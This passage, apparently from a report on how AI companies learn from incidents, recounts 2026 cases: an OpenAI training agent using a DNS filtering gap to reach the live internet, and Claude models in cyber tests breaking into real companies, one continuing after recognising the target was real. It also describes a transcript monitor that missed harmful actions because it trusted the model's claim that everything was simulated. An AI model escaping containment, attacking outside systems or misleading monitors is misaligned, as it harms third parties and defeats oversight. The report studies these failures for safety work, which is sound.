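OpenAI already had a rule for single training runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring tools that alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Those teams then have another 30 minutes to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and they must pause the run unless they can establish that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default when staff are unsure, whereas OpenAI went ahead with GPT-4o even though staff had been unsure.

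On 20 September, an AI agent in training was doing a search task in which, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, the internet's address book, and used it to reach a public chatbot service. In arguing that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

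OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the kill switch failed, so even stopping the affected run may not have gone smoothly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, though the first date seems to refer to the single run. An Associated Press story, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), places the wider decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. Pressure from those other incidents may have contributed, but OpenAI's own report gives the gap in its network restrictions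 as the reason.

On these dates, OpenAI took up to five days to decide on the wider pause and about six more to fix the gap and check the repair. The last step was probably the longest but the least dangerous, because a model that isn't running can't reach the internet. Each extra day of investigation harms users while a faulty chatbot stays in use, but during a pause the company loses money and time instead. Staff can then be more thorough without putting users at risk, though their employer has a strong reason to hurry them.

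OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on doing more red-teaming, in which people or models try to break the defences. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI now trains such models with no live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

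Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it covers only the last of the four delays. Someone must first notice the problem and give the order. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who has authority over safeguards for the company's most capable models. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If the company followed this arrangement in September, its leaders both ordered the pause and ended it.

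In Darfur, nobody had clear authority over all the agencies, and recommendations waited for months. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, could stop the work whenever they chose, but they also judged whether their own conditions for resuming had been met. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it resumed on 1 October, six days after the wider pause became public.

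## How AI companies learn, or fail to learn, from incidents

OpenAI closed the gap in its network restrictions and resumed training within days. Learning from the episode takes longer. A lesson usually has to pass through five stages before it prevents another incident, and it can stop at any of them. The table applies these stages to the hypothetical chatbot that wrongly told people they could safely take two medicines together.

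| Stage | What should happen | How the lesson can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Staff save the bad replies and note when they began | Nobody logs a fault that seems to have harmed no one |
| Cause | Staff find that the update weakened the model's knowledge of drug interactions | They settle on the first plausible cause, such as a badly worded instruction |
| Changed test or rule | Every new version has to answer 500 questions about combining medicines | Staff repair this version and add no test |
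| Check | Someone confirms that the new test would have caught the old fault | The model passes the test and still misleads real users |
| Sharing | Other developers try the same questions on their own models | The company keeps its account private |

If each of the five stages worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of lessons would get through all of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If four stages worked 90% of the time and one worked 20% of the time, 13% would get through. Making the four good stages perfect would raise this only to 20%, while raising the weak one to 60% would raise it to 39%. So a company that already investigates incidents well may gain little from improving its investigations if another stage is weak.

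### Claude in other people's systems

Anthropic has published enough about four incidents in 2026 for outsiders to follow a lesson through most of these stages. Before releasing a model, the company tests how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, so that it can choose suitable safeguards. In one common exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text.

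Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what went wrong in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is normal in such tests.

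Four models got into real systems:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers to selected partners, published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the repository removed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
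- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic keeps transcripts of its tests, so it had a record of all this from the start, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped its cyberattack tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three of the four incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

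The first search covered 141,006 test runs and relied on an AI agent, which missed some transcripts. Staff found these, and so the January incident, in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved the record before the review began.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing similar that was as serious. This is reassuring, but the result needs some independent checking because Claude was reviewing its own behaviour.

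### A diagnosis revised after six weeks

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated, and it had mostly behaved as if this were true. Anthropic also found it somewhat encouraging that its most recent model had stopped on its own.

Anthropic had changed its view by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The assessment attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

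The new diagnosis came from experiments as well as from reading the transcripts. Staff restarted a model from the middle of an incident, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, better evidence should have stopped it. With better evidence, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

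The research model also looked worse than before when staff reran its transcript. It continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote, and explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The speed was justified because other companies needed to know at once that test machines might be online, and the July account was right about that. But Anthropic could have given this warning just as quickly while leaving open what part the models played in the incidents.

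The revision matters because the remedy depends on the diagnosis. An operational failure calls for better isolation and clearer instructions, but a fault in the models also requires the company to change how it trains and tests them, which is closer to double-loop learning.

Staff found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but they identified a decision that had probably made it worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting round the obstacle, and one without. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls dropping the exercises a mistake. As with the GPT-4o update, people's preference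 for a version had outweighed a weak sign of trouble.

Later experiments support this explanation. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A half-trained model scored 6. Anthropic finished training it in two ways: Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, and a version trained with more of these exercises had a median of 2. The comparison used simulated situations and an AI grader, so it is stronger evidence that the exercises help than of how much they would have helped in the real incidents.

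Anthropic already knew of both faults and had described milder forms in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' test results. In one simulated business, for instance, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical, then reasoned its way into doing it. But until the incidents, the company had not tracked biased reasoning closely or measured it from one training run to the next.

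### What Anthropic changed and how it checked

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists the first remedies. The company paused outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built software that blocks an action, ends the run and alerts a person if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It asked outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the machines are isolated, check that the exercise can be solved, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor every run as it happens.

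Anthropic also added a test it had never tried before, an exercise that mixes signs that it is simulated with signs that it is real and has no permitted solution.

Anthropic had missed an earlier chance to do some of this. In April, worried about increasingly capable models, it began a large effort to strengthen its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The staff protecting the company's own systems understood how dangerous a capable model could be, but nobody applied that reasoning to a test on someone else's machines.

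A company can also fail to learn from a problem its software has detected if people dismiss the warning. During a month-long freeze that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for faults, such as being broken or allowing a model to cheat, and repaired them before using them again. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty exercises stayed in training longer than necessary.

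The September assessment is most useful where Anthropic tests its own remedies. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still worrying. The newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real system.

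Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. The new software that blocks actions in real time reliably caught them. A second system, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the most serious case, because it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When staff removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Without this check, Anthropic could have wrongly listed the monitor among its remedies.

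METR has agreed with Anthropic to run an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have Anthropic's permission to share confidential information. An outside check is needed because Anthropic designed both the remedies and the tests of those remedies.

### Could one company have warned another?

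Meta and Google had similar incidents, but the dates mostly rule out the possibility that the companies ignored one another's mistakes.

| Company | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | January, and from April onwards | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | 30 July and 9 September |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |
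| OpenAI | Between late June and mid-July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Meta | Before 5 August | By 5 August | 5 August |

The OpenAI dates are the ones outside investigators examined, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) gives the date of Meta's announcement. Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

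OpenAI's disclosure came two months after Google's incidents, so Google could not have learned from it, and Anthropic could not have used it to prevent the spring incidents. Anthropic missed the real opportunity in January. If it had spotted the first incident then, it could have told Irregular that the machines were online, and Irregular could have checked its other tests months before the Gemini models used them.

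Willison (2026) notes that Irregular ran the Google test and was also involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A fault at a shared supplier can affect several customers at once, but the supplier can also warn them all. Google heard about its incidents a few days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, which suggests that Irregular had started to check its other work.

A single warning would not have covered all three incidents. Reuters attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas an OpenAI agent escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Checking that the internet was switched off would have helped only in the first two cases.

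Google decided that its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It may have thought them minor, since Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems. By then the practical lesson was public because Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July. But for seven weeks outsiders didn't know that the problem had also affected Google, and they learned it from a newspaper. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta announced its incident early and promised a full retrospective.

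### Published policies and public records

Most AI companies have written policies for dealing with incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and notes which practices each clearly includes.

| Practice | Developers, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| Rewards for people who report security flaws | 8 |
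| Monitoring of users | 7 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
| Monitoring of what models produce | 6 |
| A process for responding to incidents | 5 |
| Red-teaming | 5 |
| Ways for employees to raise concerns | 4 |
| Ways to trace a model's output after it leaves the service | 2 |

Meta's framework clearly included none of the eight. Several others mentioned a practice without explaining how it worked.

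These counts measure promises, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge, and practice can be better or worse. OpenAI's policy mentions an incident response plan without giving details, yet the company's account of the GPT-4o update was very thorough. Anthropic's policy describes how it responds to incidents, but Claude still broke into real systems for months without anyone at the company noticing. None of the eight practices covers the later stages of learning from an incident, such as turning it into a new test and checking that the test works.

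Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of failures in cloud services that run generative AI. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of these failures. A company that invests only in monitors would have learned of more than a third of them later, or might have missed them. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields also collect reports of near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for this.

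Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that legal duties and official guidance work when an AI system fails. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and removed older incidents, deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other unsuitable cases, leaving 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the reports for words suggesting that someone had met each of nine provisions from the EU's AI Act and data protection law and from voluntary American guidance.

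A study of 480 AI incidents found no evidence, in 77.1% of them, of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release. Among the incidents where the Act's duty to report serious incidents would have been relevant, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Organisations had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, mostly in response to events. Their own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest.

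These figures don't show that 77.1% of the organisations broke the law. The AI Act dates from 2024, many of the incidents are older or happened outside Europe, and a news report may leave out monitoring that took place. The 5% figure is probably too low, because an organisation that catches a fault early may fix it before any journalist hears of it.

Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to a different comparison. Among incidents that organisations detected themselves, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. They warn that well-run organisations may simply be better at both detection and compliance. A more basic problem is that the software treated the way an incident was detected as one sign of compliance, so incidents found internally were almost certain to score well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether monitoring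 makes a company behave better in other respects.

Public databases have trouble even with the first stage, the record. The OECD's monitor has two entries, both with summaries written by AI, that appear to describe the same event at Meta. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the model altered another company's internal systems, which the monitor classes as harm to property. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. A researcher studying harm could reach either conclusion, depending on which entry they read.

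Finding incidents with a common cause is harder still. The AI Incident Database has several schemes for classifying its records by cause or by harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. An engineer who wanted every case of a test environment wrongly connected to the internet would have to search by hand.

### What companies must report by law

Four laws require, or will soon require, some developers to report incidents or submit to audits.

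**California.** SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the most capable models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of incident that count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
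- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to a million dollars.

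Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. They have two days to report an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later. Developers of the most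 powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

Anthropic's incidents would probably not have met the American definitions, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it was doing. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify because OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unapproved message board, but to qualify it would still have had to involve deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The chatbot's wrong advice about medicines would not count in California, even if someone died, unless the death came from a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. In the EU, a death could make it reportable if the law covered the system.

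The reports will also do little to spread lessons. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that the California and New York laws don't require reports to be made public. In the EU, some kinds of report go to national authorities and others to the AI Office, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

Short deadlines can also leave regulators with a mistaken explanation. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. If New York's law had applied, the company would have had to report them by 27 July, and a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 8 August. It published its revised diagnosis on 9 September, so a single early report would have given regulators the explanation that it later withdrew. In its template for high-risk systems, the European Commission sensibly asks for a likely cause first and leaves the root cause to a final report.

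Audits could help with follow-up, which incident reports don't cover, because an auditor who returns each year can ask whether last year's remedy is still in place and whether anyone has tested it. Whether the Illinois audits do this will depend on how closely the auditors look at past incidents.

### Candour under investigation

Anthropic wrote in July that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff describe what made a mistake possible without looking for someone to blame. This protects engineers from their managers, but it doesn't protect the company from regulators.

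In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

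The FTC has good reason to ask for internal records, since they are likely to contain the best evidence if a company has misled its customers about safety. But a company's lawyers may now hesitate to approve a sentence like the one in which Anthropic called a training decision a mistake. Engineers who expect an investigator to read their notes may write less, and lessons then go unrecorded. Aid workers are similarly tempted to write less when they expect their evaluation to reach donors. It is too early to tell whether the subpoenas have had this effect, because Anthropic published its frankest account before the FTC confirmed them.

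American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

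The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards and publishes what it learns. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

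An AI version might accept reports from engineers and outside testers, and warn others of the hazard without naming the source. If an employee had noticed in January that a test machine was online, such a system could have alerted every company using similar tests. Regulators could still demand a company's own logs, because the protection would cover only the report and not the underlying facts.

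An anonymous incident-reporting scheme like aviation's would be weaker in AI. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier AI companies, so readers could often guess which company a report came from. Aviation's scheme also protects individuals who make honest mistakes. Giving a company the same protection could let it report a known danger, keep selling the product and escape the consequences. It would be safer to protect the employees who report and hold the company responsible for what it does next.

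### The case for publishing

The events of July are the strongest evidence for public disclosure. OpenAI announced its incident on a Tuesday, and by Friday Anthropic had found three of its own. No regulator had asked Anthropic to look, and the affected organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. A confidential reporting system might have passed on the same warning, but only if OpenAI had reported to it and someone had recognised that the warning applied to other companies' tests.

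Publication also lets outsiders challenge the explanation. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could build on its analysis. A company that revises its views in public is easier to correct the next time. Anthropic's first diagnosis, in July, had been too favorable to the model, and the company might never have revised it if the analysis had stayed confidential.

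OpenAI gained from outside scrutiny too. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had planned to spend two days on its premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had compiled the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts (METR, 2026). They spent six days there in all and published their findings in August. Six days is still short for an incident that involved several agents over many days, and OpenAI controlled the terms of access. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as theirs, left some matters undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

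The public also has an interest in disclosure. Customers choosing between models, and organisations whose systems a model might enter, can't judge a company's record if the company decides which incidents they hear about. Google's decision to say nothing may have been defensible for its three incidents taken alone. But if every company had done the same, nobody outside those companies would have known that four leading developers had the same kind of problem within a few months.

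Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as protecting victims' privacy and not teaching attackers, but they also have commercial ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though it dealt with a different subject. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had removed evidence behind them, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

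Aviation uses both approaches. People report near misses to NASA in confidence, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its reports. By law, nobody can use those reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier to be open about causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to also treat incidents according to their severity, by logging them systematically and investigating the most serious in depth. Its proposal doesn't include confidentiality.

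The choice between confidential and public reporting could reasonably depend on whether an incident reached anyone outside the company and its testers. A tester who finds a machine wrongly connected to the internet before any model has used it could report this in confidence. Once a model has entered an outsider's system, the company should publish what happened, say which causes are still uncertain, and give a date for the next update.

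## A real-time evaluation designed for a deployed AI model

This section applies the humanitarian method to a deployed AI assistant to see how much of the method carries over and where it has to change. The company, the assistant and the figures are hypothetical.

A company runs an assistant that handles 140 million conversations a week. It releases an update that makes the assistant warmer and lets it remember earlier conversations. Before the update, about 40 people a week sent complaints describing distress, for example because the assistant had agreed that their friends were tired of them. In the first full week after the release, 110 people did. The company's classifiers show nothing unusual, because they are built to detect instructions on self-harm and the assistant isn't giving any.

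Chance is a poor explanation, because with an average of 40, the count would go above 55 in only about one week in a hundred. But the update may not be the cause either. People could have learned to complain from a newspaper story, or the company could have made the report button easier to find.

### The design

| Feature | In this evaluation | Failure it should prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggers | Complaints from distressed users, per million conversations, stay at double their usual rate for a week; or a credible report connects the assistant with a death or serious injury; or three staff testers ask in writing | Nobody asks for an evaluation until it is too late |
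| Questions | Five | A small team gets a list it can't answer |
| Team | Four people, one of them an outsider | Evaluators share the company's assumptions |
| Data | Access agreed in advance, and records preserved on the first day | Evaluators see only what the product team shows them |
| Timetable | Ten working days | Findings arrive after the decisions |
| Midpoint feedback | A meeting on the fifth day | Mistakes survive into the report, and staff wait for it before correcting anything |
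| Recommendations | Five at most, each with a person and a date | Nobody takes charge of a long list |
| Named executive | A written answer within five working days | Nobody has the authority to insist on changes, as in Darfur |
| Later check | 30 days after the report | Managers accept recommendations and do nothing |

The complaints trigger uses a rate so that user growth alone doesn't set it off. Here the rate rose from 0.29 to 0.79 per million. The testers' trigger is included because testers of the GPT-4o update had doubts but couldn't make anyone look into them. Only the chief executive can call off an evaluation, and a committee of the board has to accept the reasons. IFRC's similar rule for relief operations doesn't require anyone to accept the reasons.

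The evaluators have five questions:

1. Did the update cause the rise in complaints?
2. What does the assistant now do differently when someone is distressed, and is it worse for them?
3. Whom do the complaints leave out?
4. What did staff know before the launch, and who decided to go ahead?
5. Should the company be trying to keep distressed people talking to the assistant at all?

The fifth question is about the plan, and a product manager may well want to drop it because the company has already launched the update. The team therefore can't drop a question without the outsider's agreement. The questions don't include "How many people has the update harmed?" because nobody could answer it in ten days.

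The team leader comes from internal audit, whose staff report to the board rather than to the product managers. An engineer from another product knows how the company keeps its logs and releases its updates, and a researcher knows how people use the assistant. The member from outside the company has run a crisis helpline and evaluated other helplines.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise in assessing advanced models and should be independent, holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Independence matters more for this outsider, since the company already has plenty of people who understand models. A model update followed by a wave of malware would require an evaluator with a different background, so the company needs a list of outsiders with varied backgrounds, all under contract before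 anything goes wrong.

The only outsider on the four-person team can easily lose an argument, so the design lets that person choose which conversations the team samples, speak directly to the board committee, and add a page to the report that nobody at the company can edit.

### Access to the data

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors of AI companies should at a minimum be able to send a system large numbers of requests. For some claims they also need access to versions that the company doesn't intend to release, and to records such as incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. The fourth question depends on the meeting notes and decision logs. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping the organisational history of an incident, including design changes made after release and how they were approved.

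On the first morning, the engineers preserve all this, along with both versions of the assistant, before routine deletion can remove it. The team can read conversations that people attached to their complaints and those of users who have agreed to research. For everyone else, it gets only software-written summaries with names and other identifying details removed.

Outsiders with deep access can also leak secrets or have them stolen. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that matches kinds of access to their risks. A company could use a similar matrix to decide in advance what an outsider may see and on whose computers. NTIA, a US government agency, lists the risk that companies or others will take legal action against researchers for breach of contract or copyright, so the agreement should rule out such action over work that it permits.

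### Ten working days

| Working day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (Monday) | Engineers preserve the records. The executive decides whether to bring back the old version while the team works. The team writes a one-page plan |
| 2 to 4 | The team compares the two versions, reads the complaints and interviews staff |
| 5 | The team presents its first findings to the product team and the executive |
| 6 to 8 | The team checks their objections, and talks to people who complained, to families and to helplines |
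| 9 | The team discusses draft recommendations with the engineers who would carry them out |
| 10 | The team hands over a report of at most 3,000 words |
| 15 | The executive answers in writing |
| 30 calendar days after the report | The outsider checks what has changed |

Cosgrave and colleagues advise adding five to seven days to a relief mission so that the evaluators can discuss their findings between site visits and write a draft before they leave. The AI team does not travel between sites, so it saves much of that time.

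To answer the first two questions, the team takes 1,000 conversations in which a user showed distress, half from before the update and half from after it. It cuts each one off after a user message and has both versions write the next reply. Four support workers from outside the company rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. At two minutes a reply, rating the 2,000 replies takes about 67 hours in total, or two and a half working days for each rater.

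Suppose the raters judge 4% of the old version's replies harmful and 8% of the new version's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about two to six percentage points. That is good evidence that the update made the replies worse, although the raters can't tell what the users would have done next.

At the meeting on day 5, an engineer points out that the test ran without the new memory feature, so the replies may differ from those users saw. The evaluators repeat the test with the feature on, and the share of harmful replies rises to 12%. About half the harm therefore comes from the warmer tone and half from the memory feature, which keeps bringing up a person's worst nights. Without the engineer's objection, the evaluators would have attributed the harm to the tone alone, and the company would have fixed only half of the problem.

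The final report makes four recommendations:

- The head of engineering should switch the memory off at once in conversations that show distress.
- The head of training should correct the tone within three weeks.
- The head of testing should add the comparison to the tests that can block a launch, before the next update.
- The executive should decide by the end of the following month whether longer conversations should still count as a success when the user is in distress.

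The last of these would change a rule instead of fixing an error, so it is the one most likely to go nowhere.

The executive must have the power to withdraw the update and should not be the person who approved it. Cosgrave and colleagues' rules for a management response require an agency that rejects a conclusion to state its evidence against it. The AI design adds a deadline. If the executive hasn't answered by day 15, the engineers restore the old version for everyone. A relief agency couldn't do this because it can't return a camp to an earlier state.

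A month after the report, the outsider returns for two days and repeats the comparison with 1,000 new conversations, because the engineers may have trained the assistant on the original ones. The company then publishes the main findings, the executive's answer and the results of the repeated comparison.

### Where a model differs from a relief operation

Relief evaluators almost never run experiments. Krueger and Sagmeister reviewed 44 reports and found virtually none in which the evaluators had tried to sample at random or compare groups under experimental conditions. An AI developer, by contrast, can send the same message to two versions of a model thousands of times. An evaluation of a model should therefore include a comparison whenever the cause of its behavior is in doubt, which requires the company to keep the old version working after each update.

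Some comparisons are already in the records. Suppose that the company had first released the update to a tenth of its users for a week. At the old rate, that group would have sent about four complaints from distressed users, and in fact it sent 11. Chance alone would produce 11 or more about three times in a thousand. The evaluators can find this on the second day without exposing anyone to anything new, and it also bears on what staff could have known. (It doesn't prove that they were careless. A company that watches a hundred such figures will see at least one this unusual in about a quarter of all weeks.)

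A live experiment would provide stronger evidence. If the company gave a random half of its users the old version, it could expect about 20 complaints a week from that half and 55 from the other. But some distressed people would then be left, without knowing it, on a version that the company already suspects of hurting them. The design should therefore allow live trials of a repair but not of a suspected fault.

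Developers can also undo many changes within hours, whereas an agency that has bought 20,000 tents can't easily exchange them for stoves. If one conversation in 500 involves distress, the assistant has 40,000 such conversations a day, and the update adds about 3,200 harmful replies to them each day. Waiting for the midpoint meeting on Friday would add 12,800 harmful replies, and waiting for the final report would add 35,200. A timetable copied from relief work would be too slow, so the executive has to decide whether to restore the old version on the first morning, with only the complaints as evidence. If restoring it turned out to be a mistake, most users would have a slightly less friendly assistant for two weeks.

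The disadvantage of an easy rollback is that the product team will want to move on once the complaints stop, and the next update may contain the same memory feature. The evaluation should continue after a rollback, and the company should not release the update again until the executive has answered.

An AI company also has a stronger motive to hide bad news than a relief agency does. Relief agencies respond to an earthquake they didn't cause, and even a poor response usually leaves people better off than none. The company's own update may have caused the harm, so the evaluation report could help someone sue it. The engineers who preserve the records should therefore not report to the product team, and the board committee should receive the evaluation report at the same time as the executive. Staff interviews are less reliable as a result, so the evaluators should look for what testers wrote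 before the launch, when nobody had a reason to be careful.

People harmed by an AI system may not know that it played any part, and may never have used it, whereas the families above the bridge in the valley in Pakistan knew that they had no tents. A woman whose brother stops answering her calls can't tell that an assistant has been encouraging him to cut off his family. Even users seldom complain. The update adds about 22,400 harmful replies a week but only 70 complaints.

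The evaluators therefore spend part of three of the ten days talking to people outside the company, such as helpline staff, who can say whether callers have begun to mention an assistant. Eight or ten of these conversations could reveal a kind of harm that is missing from the logs. The complaints form should also accept reports from people who have no account.

The team should also contact users of other companies' products that run on the same model, directly where it can. Krueger and Sagmeister cite a warning from an FAO evaluation that an agency's partners, when asked to survey the people they serve, have a conflict of interest and may keep compromising answers to themselves. A business that has built a popular app on the assistant has the same conflict.

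Most of this design fails if people can download the model, because the company can't roll back their copies. The evaluation would have to happen before the company publishes the weights. The company could offer the new version only through its own service for a month or two, with the same triggers, and publish the weights only after an evaluation or a quiet period. After that, recommendations can cover only warnings, advice to the largest companies that host the model, and changes to the next version. The trial period would delay every open release, but the delay is useful because a fault in an open model lasts as long as people keep using it.

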